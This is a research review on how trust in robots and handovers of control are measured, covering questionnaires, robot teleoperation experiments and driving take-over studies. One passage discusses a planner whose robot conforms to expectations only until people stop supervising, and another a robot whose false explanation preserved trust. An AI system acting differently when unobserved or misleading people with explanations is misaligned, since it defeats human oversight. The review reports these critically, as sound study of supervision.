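Experts at the HRI Scale Database check each questionnaire against 13 guidelines for developing scales. They find that Schaefer's scale meets 31% of them and the Jian scale 46%. They object that Jian and colleagues tested words but published sentences, without reporting how they turned one into the other. The first version of the MDMT scores 62% and the second only 23%, largely because the details of the second version's development are in Ullman's dissertation. The percentages therefore reflect how well the published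 papers document a scale, and a low one doesn't prove that the scale measures badly. Two less well-known scales for trust in robots score 77% and 85%.

Whether trust and distrust are opposites affects how to score the Jian scale. Jian and colleagues concluded that they are, because words rated high for trust were rated low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But this finding is about the meanings of words, so it doesn't rule out a person both trusting and distrusting the same machine. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people watch interactions with an automated vehicle or a chatbot that was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A single trust factor fitted the answers poorly, while separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

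Suppose one operator gives every positive and every negative statement a 6, because the robot drives well but the operator stays wary of it. Reversing the negative answers gives an average of 4.3. Another operator, who has no opinion, marks 4 throughout and averages 4.0. Their combined scores are nearly the same, though the first may well be the better supervisor. Reporting trust and distrust separately shows the difference between them.

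Scores on the Jian scale respond to what people learn about a machine. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. The car that performed well scored 1.6 standard deviations higher than the one that performed badly. A statistical model that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variance in how willing people said they were to use each system. People answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so some of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent. The study also produced a three-item version, which would be short enough to give before and after each transfer of control. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale skews answers toward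 trust.

Answers within each MDMT subscale are consistent, but the subscales also correlate with one another, often above 0.5. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), with 798 participants, found that responses to the first version fitted two kinds of trust better than four. Malle and Ullman reply that the subscales can still react differently to new information. In Ullman's dissertation, news about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings most. They accept that the measure needs more validation and that HRI has few established standards to validate it against. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that the MDMT may not work reliably in actual interactions because it was validated using sentences describing a robot's behaviour, and raises the same concern about Schaefer's scale.

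People also have trouble applying some questionnaire words to robots. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues told participants about a robot that had gone into the wrong room and later offered to lead them out of a fire. On average, participants marked 34% of the MDMT's sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to any robot, compared with 7% of the capability and reliability items. Some participants instead reinterpreted a word and then gave a rating. One could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, and people who reasoned this way often gave top marks for being genuine, so a robot's trust score can rise because people think it is too simple to lie.

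In a second study, with 126 people, items that many considered inapplicable received more "neither agree nor disagree" answers and, on Schaefer's scale, more answers of 0%. So a 0% may mean "this question makes no sense" instead of "I don't trust it at all". Average trust scores hardly changed when participants could opt out, so the problem is mainly how to interpret the answers.

### Choosing how much a car should drive

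Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, came closer to asking about a transfer of control. They recruited 206 licensed drivers online, aged 20 to 73, two-thirds of whom drove daily. Participants imagined sitting in the driver's seat of an autonomous car in two scenarios, each with three scenes. In one, another car cuts in from the right on a busy highway. In the other, the participant's car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school comes into view from behind trees.

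Each scene was a computer-generated image of the view over the dashboard, with a short narration. Half the participants saw an interface with little information and half saw one with much more. The order of the scenarios varied. After each scene, participants chose one or more actions, such as checking their phone, letting the car carry on, putting their hands on the wheel or taking over. The researchers converted each choice to an SAE level from 0 to 3 and averaged the levels if someone picked several. Participants also ticked statements about the car, such as "I feel that the car is reliable". Each ticked statement added or subtracted a point, giving a trust score between −2 and 4.

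People who trusted the car more tended to leave more to it (r = 0.576), but trust statistically accounts for only a third of the variation in how much autonomy they chose. Those who trusted it more in one scenario also tended to trust it more in the other (r = 0.580), but their autonomy choices in the two scenarios were uncorrelated (r = −0.002). A driver who let the car handle the highway was no more likely than anyone else to let it drive itself near the school. Asking people once how much autonomy they generally want the car to have would therefore be a poor way to predict when they will take control back.

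The near-zero correlation is a little odd, because Tanevska and colleagues report that trust also correlated with autonomy within each scenario. If those correlations were all about 0.58, trust alone should have produced a correlation of about 0.2 between the two autonomy choices (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58). Something seems to have cancelled this effect. Perhaps some drivers relax on highways and worry near schools while others do the reverse, but we can't tell from the published figures.

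Before seeing any scene, participants also filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes to autonomous cars. Those attitudes correlated at −0.583 with trust and at −0.369 with chosen autonomy, so the trust score partly reflects opinions people already held, and the choice of autonomy depends more on the situation. Participants' own driving habits, including errors and risk-taking, correlated with neither trust nor chosen autonomy.

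These results are preliminary, because Tanevska and colleagues had calculated correlations but not yet done a full statistical analysis. They write that the amount of information on the interface influenced trust, but give no figures. The scoring is also rough, because a participant who ticks three mild compliments gets a higher trust score than one who ticks a single strong one. No participant was in a car, so letting an imaginary car merge carried no risk, and a picture doesn't show how quickly the gap is closing.

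### Control over a household robot

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied how much control people want over a robot at home. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. The 21 participants watched a 90-second video of a mobile robot with an arm doing household jobs, then read about four versions of it. For each version they rated six statements, on matters such as control, predictability and responsibility, from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted this model to the averages:

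$$\text{agency} = 3.365 - 0.865A - 1.996P + 0.980AP + 1.250R$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, $P$ is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and $R$ is 1 if the participant expressed trust in that third party. Each is otherwise 0. With $R = 0$, the model gives these values:

| Version of the robot | Who programs or operates it | Predicted agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user drives it remotely | User | 3.4 |
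| It learns from the user's demonstrations, then acts by itself | User | 2.5 |
| It is fully autonomous | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A professional drives it remotely | Professional | 1.4 |

Third-party involvement lowered the sense of agency more than autonomy did. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. But participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot that learned from them, while for the fully autonomous robot they read only about an on-off switch. The extra point of agency may therefore come from being able to take control back rather than from having taught the robot. An experiment that varied the two separately would be easy to run and directly useful for testing transfers of control.

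Participants then ranked the four versions for household tasks, and the researchers analysed six of these tasks. For watering plants and fetching mail, participants mostly preferred one of the two robots that act by themselves. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, the most common first choice was the robot they drove themselves. That robot was by far the most common first choice for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching medication, and the fully autonomous robot ranked last for both tasks. People also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped than when a person did.

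Some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would drive themselves because they doubted they could control it well, which fits Lee and Moray's account of trust weighed against self-confidence. The researchers recruited all 21 participants at one university. All were between 18 and 34, 18 were women, and the survey gave them no robot to use, which limits how far the results generalise. Older or disabled people who need such a robot every day may want something different.

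### Text, pictures and single ratings

Both studies drew conclusions about giving up control from participants who had no control to give up. Holthaus and Rossi (2023), in *Common (good) practices measuring trust in HRI*, note that researchers often measure trust from text or images, without any physical contact. They argue that no single method works for every experiment, because trust also depends on the person, the robot, the task, the surroundings and anyone else present, such as a child or a pet. A written scene fixes most of these factors in advance and misses the effects of novelty and repeated use. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, similarly argue that we learn little from scripted online video studies about how people lose and regain trust in ordinary settings.

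Scharowski and colleagues point out that researchers often write a single-item rating for one study without checking its quality, so results are hard to compare. Ayoub, Kerr and Villing observe in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that longer questionnaires give snapshots of trust, which changes during an interaction. Stopping an operator mid-task to fill in 12 items would also disturb the situation awareness that the tester wants to study.

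Self-report can reveal discomfort and a perceived loss of control that behaviour alone can hide. Scharowski and colleagues even argue that studies which record only behaviour, such as reliance, do not measure trust at all. One of Tanevska's participants felt safe in the car but still preferred to take over. A log of the controls would record only the takeover, which would suggest distrust. Another thought the car was doing its job but would have been happier knowing that taking over was possible. If that driver had not intervened, the log would have shown nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Collier and co-workers in which more robot autonomy improved performance on a grasping task but lowered users' sense of agency, a loss that performance data alone would not have shown.

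This is a good reason to ask people questions, but a weaker reason to ask them for a number. The revealing answers above were free text, and only 14 of the 206 participants wrote any. In an earlier workshop, Tanevska and colleagues had people use sticky notes to design the car's interface together. Some wanted the car to communicate only in emergencies, while others wanted to see everything it was processing and what it would do next. Two people who disagreed in this way could give the same trust rating but need opposite things from a handover.

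Holthaus and Rossi recommend combining standard scales with questions about the particular situation, direct questions about the robot's trustworthiness, and open-ended questions about why people acted as they did. After a transfer of control, an interviewer could ask what the operator expected the robot to do next, who they thought was in control, and why they took over. The tester can check the first two answers against the robot's log, so those answers provide evidence of what the operator understood as well as how they felt.

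### A high score and a poor robot

Even a perfectly valid trust questionnaire would measure a person's trust in a robot, and a high score would show nothing about whether the robot deserves it. Malle and Ullman describe the MDMT as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. The self-driving car in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* existed only as a paragraph of text. People trusted the good version because the paragraph described good performance, and they would have given it the same score if the description had been false.

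The score becomes useful when compared with a record of what the robot does. Schaefer's scale suits this comparison because some of its items are predictions. Suppose operators expect a robot to function successfully 85% of the time, but it completes only 50% of its runs through rubble. They overestimate it by 35 percentage points and are likely to hand over control when they shouldn't. If the robot completes 95% of its runs in a clean corridor, the same estimate is slightly too low.

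## Controlled experiments in which control of a robot changes hands

An experiment can record what both the person and the robot do, under conditions that another laboratory can repeat. Chiou and colleagues' experiments on the remotely operated inspection robot are a good model because in every run the robot drives badly at some points and the operator does at others, so each has a reason at times to let the other take over.

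### A run with the simulated robot

In the first experiment, the operator took a simulated robot across an 11 by 13.5 metre arena and back. On each leg, the robot crossed a region where noise in its laser scanner made the autonomous driving worse. While the robot was in another region, the experimenter put ten cards on the desk beside the operator. Each card showed two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator had to say whether they were the same shape rotated or mirror images. The noise and the cards never coincided, so an operator with good timing would steer by joypad through the noise and let the software drive during the cards.

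The researchers told operators to put the cards first because they had found that people who try to do both tasks equally well either ignore the cards or guess the answers so they can keep driving. The instruction solves that problem, but it also makes handing over the obvious choice. The experiment therefore measures how well people time a handover when they have a clear reason for one, and provides little evidence about whether they would choose to rely on the robot.

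Sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove under three arrangements. After each run they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

| Average per run | Only the operator can switch modes | Operator and software can both switch | Only the software can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
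| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for one set of cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (higher is harder) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Mode switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Letting both the software and the operator switch control seems to save 44 seconds, though the researchers acknowledge that learning may explain part of the gain. The 16 participants came from a group of 24 who had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so everyone did those runs first. The researchers varied the order of the two later arrangements, but this doesn't correct for the earlier practice.

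The switch counts add to the doubt, because the software made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed-initiative runs, and none at all for four of the 16 operators. Still, one well-timed switch can save about half a minute, which is how long a robot loses if it stands idle through a set of cards. Knowing that the software would step in may also have helped people concentrate on the cards. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would at least do something meaningful.

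People who often switched control of the robot when only they could do so also switched often seven months later, when the software could switch it too (r = 0.849). How often they switched was unrelated to how well they performed, and about three switches were enough when only the software could make them. Frequent switching therefore seems to reflect personal style more than skill or distrust.

Of the four phases of a transfer, this experiment covers the decision to hand over quite well, because it records who switched and how often. It does not test whether operators noticed the alarm and the synthetic voice that announced a release. The cards show how well operators used the time the robot freed up, but not what they knew about the robot during that time. Chiou and colleagues also do not report take-over time, although the noise began at a known place and the delay before an operator picked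 up the joypad should have been fairly easy to extract.

### Fighting for control of a real robot

The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building in Birmingham. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first experiment, searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A stuffed meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each area, the operator sketched the robot's path and the locations of the victim and the sign on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway. Shiny surfaces confused the laser, and weak WiFi in one office delayed both the video and the operator's commands.

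This time everyone drove under all three arrangements in one experiment, in varied order, and pure teleoperation replaced the software-only version. Teleoperation took 366 seconds on average, and operators who could switch modes themselves took 328 seconds, a significant improvement. When the software could switch modes too, the average was 350 seconds, which did not differ reliably from either, so the advantage mixed initiative had shown in the simulator did not reappear.

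Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict for control between the operator and the software. An operator would drive up to a hazard sign to read it, or struggle to get past the box. This slowed the robot's progress toward the centre of the room, so the software detected a drop in performance and switched to autonomy. The operator would then switch back, and the cycle could repeat. Mixed-initiative runs averaged 15.1 switches, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before making another, but this was too short to help. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer (r = 0.681), perhaps because the conflict slowed operators down, or because operators who were struggling triggered more switches.

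The sketches come closer than the cards to measuring situation awareness, because an operator who has lost track of the robot can't draw its path. Errors averaged 0.83 per run with operator-only switching, 1.5 with mixed initiative and 1.42 with teleoperation, but the differences were not significant. The totals combine wrong paths with misplaced teddy bears, so they can't show whether people lost track of the robot while it drove itself. A tester could count the two kinds of error separately with no extra work.

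Later work reduced the conflict by giving the software more information about the operator. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) used a webcam to estimate, from the angle of the operator's head, whether the operator was paying attention to the screen. A second program used the robot's path and heading to infer where the operator was trying to go. If the operator looked away while driving, the software could take over. If the operator was exploring a point of interest, the software left the operator in control with the joypad.

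Thirteen people drove a simulated robot with both the old and the new switching software. The experimenters noted each conflict they saw, and the participants called out whenever they felt one. With the new software, conflicts per run fell from 9.9 to 4.8 by the experimenters' count and from 9.0 to 3.9 by the participants'. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23. (The paper gives p = 0.23 for collisions, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to 0.023.) Completion time and workload barely changed, so those two measures alone would not have shown the improvement.

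The new software still produced about one conflict a minute. But the two counts agree closely, which suggests that operators and observers recognise much the same events as conflicts and that other laboratories could count them too. Panagopoulos and colleagues used the webcam signal only to guide the software, but it could also record where an operator's attention goes while the robot is in control, which these experiments mostly did not measure.

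### How much practice operators need

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) reports a separate experiment, first presented in 2019, that was prompted by the practice effect in the simulator. Twenty people trained for 20 to 25 minutes, passed an obstacle course with both the sensor noise and the distracting task, and then drove the same route five times. Half used a system in which only they could switch modes, and the other half had the mixed-initiative software.

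Between the first run and the fifth, the average time fell from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds in the operator-only group and from 291.5 to 281.6 in the mixed-initiative group. The groups did not differ significantly, which supports the suspicion that practice had inflated the earlier advantage of mixed initiative. An experimenter who knew the system well took 273 and 272 seconds. Chiou and colleagues conclude that participants had not reached their best performance after about an hour and a quarter. The remaining gap of about 3% is only a rough estimate, because it is based on one person driving once with each system.

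Practice also made completion times more alike across participants. In the operator-only group, their standard deviation fell from 23.8 seconds on the first run to 6.1 on the fifth. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference between two groups grows with the square of the standard deviation, so an experiment using first runs would need about 15 times as many people as one using fifth runs. That ratio is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten people, but an extra hour of practice looks easier to arrange than a much larger sample.

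It is less clear that operators learned to rely on the software. In the fifth run, the mixed-initiative group gave more correct answers on the distracting task than in a baseline test without the robot (8.5 against 6.6), while the operator-only group's score hardly changed. Chiou and colleagues think the software had freed the mixed-initiative group's attention. But the operator-only group had scored 9.0 at baseline, so the mixed-initiative group may have been catching up.

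The expert left the robot in autonomy about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the participants in their last run. In the first experiment too, people who spent longer in autonomy had worse driving scores whenever the software could switch modes. Time in autonomy is easy to log, but these results suggest that it includes time when a skilled operator would have taken the joypad, so it is not necessarily a sign of trust or skilful delegation.

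Chiou and colleagues advise future experimenters to compare at most three conditions, to introduce the interface, the robot's abilities and the task in fixed steps, and, where practical, to train people until their performance is steady. They accept that minimal training is right for studying how novices cope. In a test of control transfer, the amount of training should match the intended use. A nuclear inspector or a wheelchair user will practise for months, whereas someone who hires a car with an unfamiliar self-driving mode may get no practice.

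### Watching the robot or doing something else

The instructions in these experiments gave operators good reason to hand over control. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) instead let people decide whether to supervise the robot at all. The study recruited 79 people, nearly all students, to play ten rounds of a game in which an on-screen robot did jobs on a grid map, such as fetching coffee. In each round, participants could either watch the robot and stop it with a button if they wanted, or label pictures for extra points.

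A successful job earned 100 points and a failed one lost 200. Labelling pictures added 100, and stopping a robot that was going wrong earned 50. These rules imply a best time to stop watching. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot succeeds, and assume that a person who watches always catches a failure. The expected scores are

$$\text{watch} = 100q + 50(1-q) = 50 + 50q$$

$$\text{label pictures} = 100 + 100q - 200(1-q) = 300q - 100$$

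The two are equal at $q = 0.6$, so a participant who wants points should watch while the robot seems less than 60% reliable and label pictures once it seems more reliable.

The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's optimal route could look like a mistake. For some participants the robot always took the route they expected, for some it always took its optimal route, and for some it chose at random. A fourth, trust-aware version took the expected route until the person's trust was fairly high and the optimal route after that. Participants rated their trust after every round.

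People watched less as their trust increased. The estimated probability of watching was 72% at the lowest of four trust levels, 64% and 52% at the next two, and 23% at the highest. By the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took its own route.

This shows that supervision varies with trust, but not that people supervise when they should. Both of the robot's routes reached the goal on its own map, so it was reliable throughout and the best choice was never to watch. An experiment on over-delegation would need a robot that earns trust and then becomes unreliable, and the tester would record how many rounds pass before people start watching again.

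Zahedi and Sreedharan also excluded people who watched three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of the robot to react to its behaviour. This is reasonable for comparing robots, but it removes the people who delegated most. The reported statistics imply that only 29 of 44 people remained in the comparison between the trust-aware robot and the random one.

The total cost of the robot's routes and the participants' watching was 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the robot that always did what people expected. This saving also needs some caution, because nearly all of it comes from one job, in which the expected route cost 500 on the robot's map and the cheapest route cost 19. The expected routes for the other three jobs cost between 8 and 17.

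The method is a bit uncomfortable because the trust-aware robot behaves as expected until people stop watching, and then does things they might have stopped. Zahedi and Sreedharan defend this only where the robot's model of the task is correct, and suggest a heavy penalty for unobserved failures where the model might be wrong. The method also makes testing harder, because if a robot's behaviour depends on how likely people are to be watching, its record under observation is a poor guide to what it does unobserved.

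The experiment measures people's decisions about whether to supervise, with ten decisions per person, which is rare. The stop button gives people a simple way to take back control, but there are no reported figures for how often they pressed it, how quickly, or whether they were right to.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also give up control when they should keep it. Everyone in the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment followed the robot, even those who had just seen it fail. They could have followed the building's emergency signs instead, as *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, points out.

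Since every participant followed the robot, the experiment can't show how badly a robot has to perform before people stop following it. To find that limit, a tester would have to vary the severity of the earlier failure until some participants followed the signs instead. The experiment measures whether people let a robot choose their route. Participants controlled their own movement throughout, so there was no formal return of control, and the result shows little about how people would take back control of a machine.

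Salem and co-workers found something similar without an emergency. In their experiment, a robot in a home setting behaved either correctly or erratically, then made odd requests that would damage property or breach someone's privacy. Participants rated the erratic robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. Salem and Dautenhahn, in *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, report that several participants said they had complied "because it was an experiment", and a few said they had been on autopilot. Researchers would need both the questionnaire and the behaviour to see that people noticed the fault but were still about as willing to comply.

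An experiment by Cantucci and colleagues with 373 people seems to have found the reverse. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) reports that the robot's competence was the main influence on trust-based delegation of a task. Perhaps the results differ because of who has to act first. A person who delegates a task must decide to start something, and competence is an obvious thing to consider, whereas someone a robot is already leading or instructing must decide to refuse. Refusing is socially harder, and a corridor full of smoke leaves little time for thought. An experiment could test this by having the same robot wait for delegation in one condition and take the lead in the other.

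Haklidir worries that people may delegate based on how competent a robot seems rather than what they have agreed to let it do. Someone impressed by how smoothly a robot carries cups might also let it sort the medicine cabinet. Cantucci's finding concerns the decision to hand over a task, not whether people who delegate to a competent robot can still take the task back.

### When the robot leaves the plan

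Once the robot is in control, it may do something sensible that looks like a mistake. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied this with 82 people, mostly students, who accompanied a four-legged robot on a virtual military mission. The robot led each participant to a supply drop while the participant stayed close and counted barrels that might contain bombs. In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by the planned bridge. In the main mission, it left the planned route. It told half the participants that the river had dried up and it had found a faster way, and said nothing to the other half.

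At the end, an on-screen message told participants either that the shortcut had worked or that quicksand had blocked it and the mission had failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 four times during the main mission.

Just after the turn, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one. Its ratings had stayed level while the silent robot's had dropped. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 0.8 points. Success or failure changed the final rating by 1.6 points, about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself. The explanation did not raise workload or make people worse at counting barrels.

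The silent robot never spoke in either mission, so people may have liked the talking robot for its voice rather than its explanation. Kox and colleagues reply that the talking robot had no advantage during training, when it gave routine updates and everything went to plan. This is a fairly good answer, but with only about 20 people in each of the four versions, chance differences between the groups are visible. Participants who would later learn of a failure already rated the robot as less benevolent before it left the route.

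More important for trustworthiness, the explanation was wrong in half the missions. The robot said the river had dried up when there was quicksand. Trust still stayed level until the bad news arrived, because nobody could check the explanation. An explanation can evidently protect trust whether or not the robot deserves it. A test of transparency should therefore include some false or mistaken explanations and give people a way to discover the error, to see whether their trust changes when they do.

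This experiment covers the period of robot control in more detail than most, with trust ratings before and after the surprise, but it doesn't examine how people hand over control or take it back. The robot led from the start, and participants could neither take over the route nor go their own way. The experiment therefore can't show how many would have intervened when their trust fell by about a point. Kox and colleagues recommend giving participants more choice in how to respond.

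### Passing control within one grasp

Recent work has moved to much faster transfers. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robotic hand that straps to the user's left forearm. As the user moves the arm toward a tool, software uses a camera to detect when a tool it has learned to grasp is within reach, then closes the fingers while the user keeps moving the arm. Once the grip is firm, a headset plays the word "grasped" and the user takes control of the tool, nodding to start a drill or squeeze a spray bottle and nodding again to stop. Shaking the head opens the hand at any time.

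This design makes the conflict seen with the inspection robot less likely. While both are active, the person controls the arm and the software controls the fingers, so they rarely compete for the same joint. Control then switches when the grasp is complete, which the user can hear and feel, rather than in response to a hidden measure of performance. Users rated the spoken signal 6.1 out of 7, higher than any other component.

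Forty-four people practised for 5 to 10 minutes and then did five two-handed tasks, including drilling a hole and lighting candles, three times each. Average completion time fell 23%, from 306 to 235 seconds. The success rate rose from 84.5% to 89.1%, but this change was not significant. Each run used a different version of the grasping software, in varied order. The most reliable version had a success rate of 93.6%, about ten percentage points higher than the others. It may also have been the slowest, perhaps because the hand closed only when the user had positioned it carefully.

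The safety of this arrangement depends on the user's veto, a head shake. Users rated the reliability of the head gestures at only 4.8 out of 7, and Koczy and colleagues do not report how often people used the veto, how often it failed or how long the hand took to open. They also do not report the time between the word "grasped" and the first nod, which would be the closest measure of take-over time for this device. The experiment therefore shows that people can complete tasks while control passes back and forth, but it does not measure the individual transfers.

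The veto has limits even when it works. Once the hand is fully open, the software may close it again on whatever is within reach. Opening the hand is also a poor response when it is holding a running drill, so a frightened user would have to remember to nod before shaking their head. A tester could stage both situations safely with a dummy tool.

All the participants had two working hands, so the results don't show how the device would serve people who need it. Their average time hardly improved between the second run and the third, but four more experienced users, competing for the fastest time and sharing tips, averaged 58 seconds. The contest was not a controlled comparison with the main study, but it suggests that a plateau within a single 45-minute session doesn't always mean people have finished learning, as the training study with the inspection robot also implied.

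### Hidden operators, low stakes and staged danger

Many robot experiments use the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person operates the robot while participants believe that it acts by itself. Aroyo and colleagues note that social robotics often relies on this technique. It can be a fair way to study the decision to hand over control, since that decision depends on what people believe about the robot. It can't show whether a particular robot deserves control, because the hidden operator supplies the skill, makes the mistakes and decides when to ask for help. Scripted robots, such as the one on the military mission, which followed a fixed path with fixed messages, have the same limitation. The inspection robot and the wearable hand ran working control software, so their failures are evidence about the machines.

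Salem and Dautenhahn warn of the opposite misunderstanding, in which some participants may see an autonomous robot as remote-controlled or as an extension of the researcher. These participants are deciding whether to trust the researcher or the university rather than the robot. Asking participants afterwards who they thought was controlling the robot would at least identify them.

Low stakes are harder to fix. In 2015, Salem and Dautenhahn described a dilemma that a reviewer had raised. Trust requires that people have something to lose, but an ethics board is very unlikely to approve an experiment in which they could really lose it. They argue that it would also be wrong to tell people that a safe robot is faulty and hard to control, because this could cause unwarranted stress. Smoke and fire alarms raise a similar concern. Even if a task did carry some risk, participants might feel safe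 because they know an established institution has approved the study.

Some experiments use a story to create stakes. In the military mission, troops would run out of supplies if the team arrived late, but Kox and colleagues concede that the game-like setting may have trivialised the outcome. Other experiments pay for results. The instructions in the monitoring game promised one cent for every ten points, so a failure by the robot cost the participant 20 cents. Small payments like this probably make people try harder, and they give the tester a correct answer to compare choices with, but they won't make anyone feel as they would about a robot on a staircase.

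A third approach uses a real hazard that the researchers can control. After a safety briefing, participants with the wearable hand used a working drill and a lighter, with some modifications to the tools. This suggests that ethical limits allow more real risk than experimenters sometimes use, at least for risks that people already accept in a workshop or kitchen.

Virtual reality lets a tester simulate a full-sized machine approaching and even hitting someone without injuring them. Driving simulators work on the same principle. The method is probably best suited to measuring attention and reaction, such as whether a person notices a mode change and how soon they act. It provides weaker evidence about the decision to hand over control, because the person knows that nothing can hurt them. A realistic enough scene could also distress them, which would raise an ethical problem.

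Simulations can leave out other things besides danger. Chiou and colleagues found that mixed initiative succeeded in simulation but lost its advantage in a real environment, although neither experiment put anyone at risk. Practice explains some of the difference. The rest seems to come from the freer task, in which operators did things the software could not interpret, such as driving up to a sign to read it.

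## Driving studies: the most developed measurements of control transfer

Many laboratories that study self-driving cars share a procedure for measuring how long people take to regain control, which the robot experiments mostly lack. Researchers have used the driving procedure so often that they can compare results from more than a hundred studies.

### The take-over experiment

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator and reads, watches a video or uses a phone while software steers and controls the speed. The car then approaches something the software can't handle, such as a stationary vehicle in its lane or a stretch without lane markings. The software signals the participant to take over with a sound, a symbol or a vibration. Most of these experiments simulate SAE Level 3, at which drivers may stop watching the road, unlike at Level 2, but must respond to such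 a signal.

The time budget is how long the car would take after the request to reach the obstacle, or some other limit of the software, if it kept its speed and lane. Take-over time is the part of that budget that passes before the driver acts. Many laboratories count the driver as having acted once they have turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, a criterion that Gold and co-workers used in 2013. Testers can also time earlier steps, such as when the driver's gaze returns to the road and when their hands reach the wheel. Suppose a driver looks up after one second, grips the wheel after two and steers after five. Most of the delay came after the driver was physically ready, so a louder alarm would probably not shorten it much.

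Other measures describe how well the driver handles the car. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, so a car moving at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a stopped lorry, has a time to collision of two seconds. Testers usually report the lowest value during the manoeuvre, called the minimum time to collision. They also record the hardest braking, the strongest sideways acceleration and the lateral deviation, which is how far the car strays from its proper position in the lane.

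### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed. Participants in one of the fastest conditions only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, while those in the slowest had a 60-second countdown.

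Comparisons within single experiments give the best evidence about causes, because everything else stays the same. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had a larger time budget. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left their hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. For example, holding a device multiplies it by $e^{0.231}$, or about 1.26. The baseline in the table below is an urgent Level 3 take-over with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other road users to consider.

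| Change from the baseline | Predicted average take-over time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 s |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No audible request | 2.66 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Age had no clear effect on take-over time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that take-over times depend mostly on how much drivers feel they need to hurry, rather than how fast they can move. Older drivers may have slower reflexes but take over promptly out of caution. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seating position first.

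Drivers take longer when they have more time, but the utility formula that Scerri and colleagues proposed for planning transfers of control treats the distribution of a person's delays as fixed while the planner varies the deadline. Delays measured with a 5-second deadline will be a poor guide to delays with a 15-second one, so a tester needs to measure both.

Practice also complicates the averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, so many of the averages include people who had recently taken over several times. A driver who has to take over once a month is more like a participant on the first trial. Studies could easily report first take-overs separately.

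### Why a fast response can be a bad one

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on take-over times, time budgets and outcomes. Its figures for an experiment by Gold and co-workers, run at 120 km/h, show why a fast response should not be treated as success. Drivers with a 5-second budget took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with a 7-second budget after 2.89. The shorter budget made drivers 0.8 seconds faster but left them 1.2 seconds less to brake or change lanes, and they drove less well. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found that quick responses came with severe braking or steering, and that a short take-over time can itself be a sign of danger.

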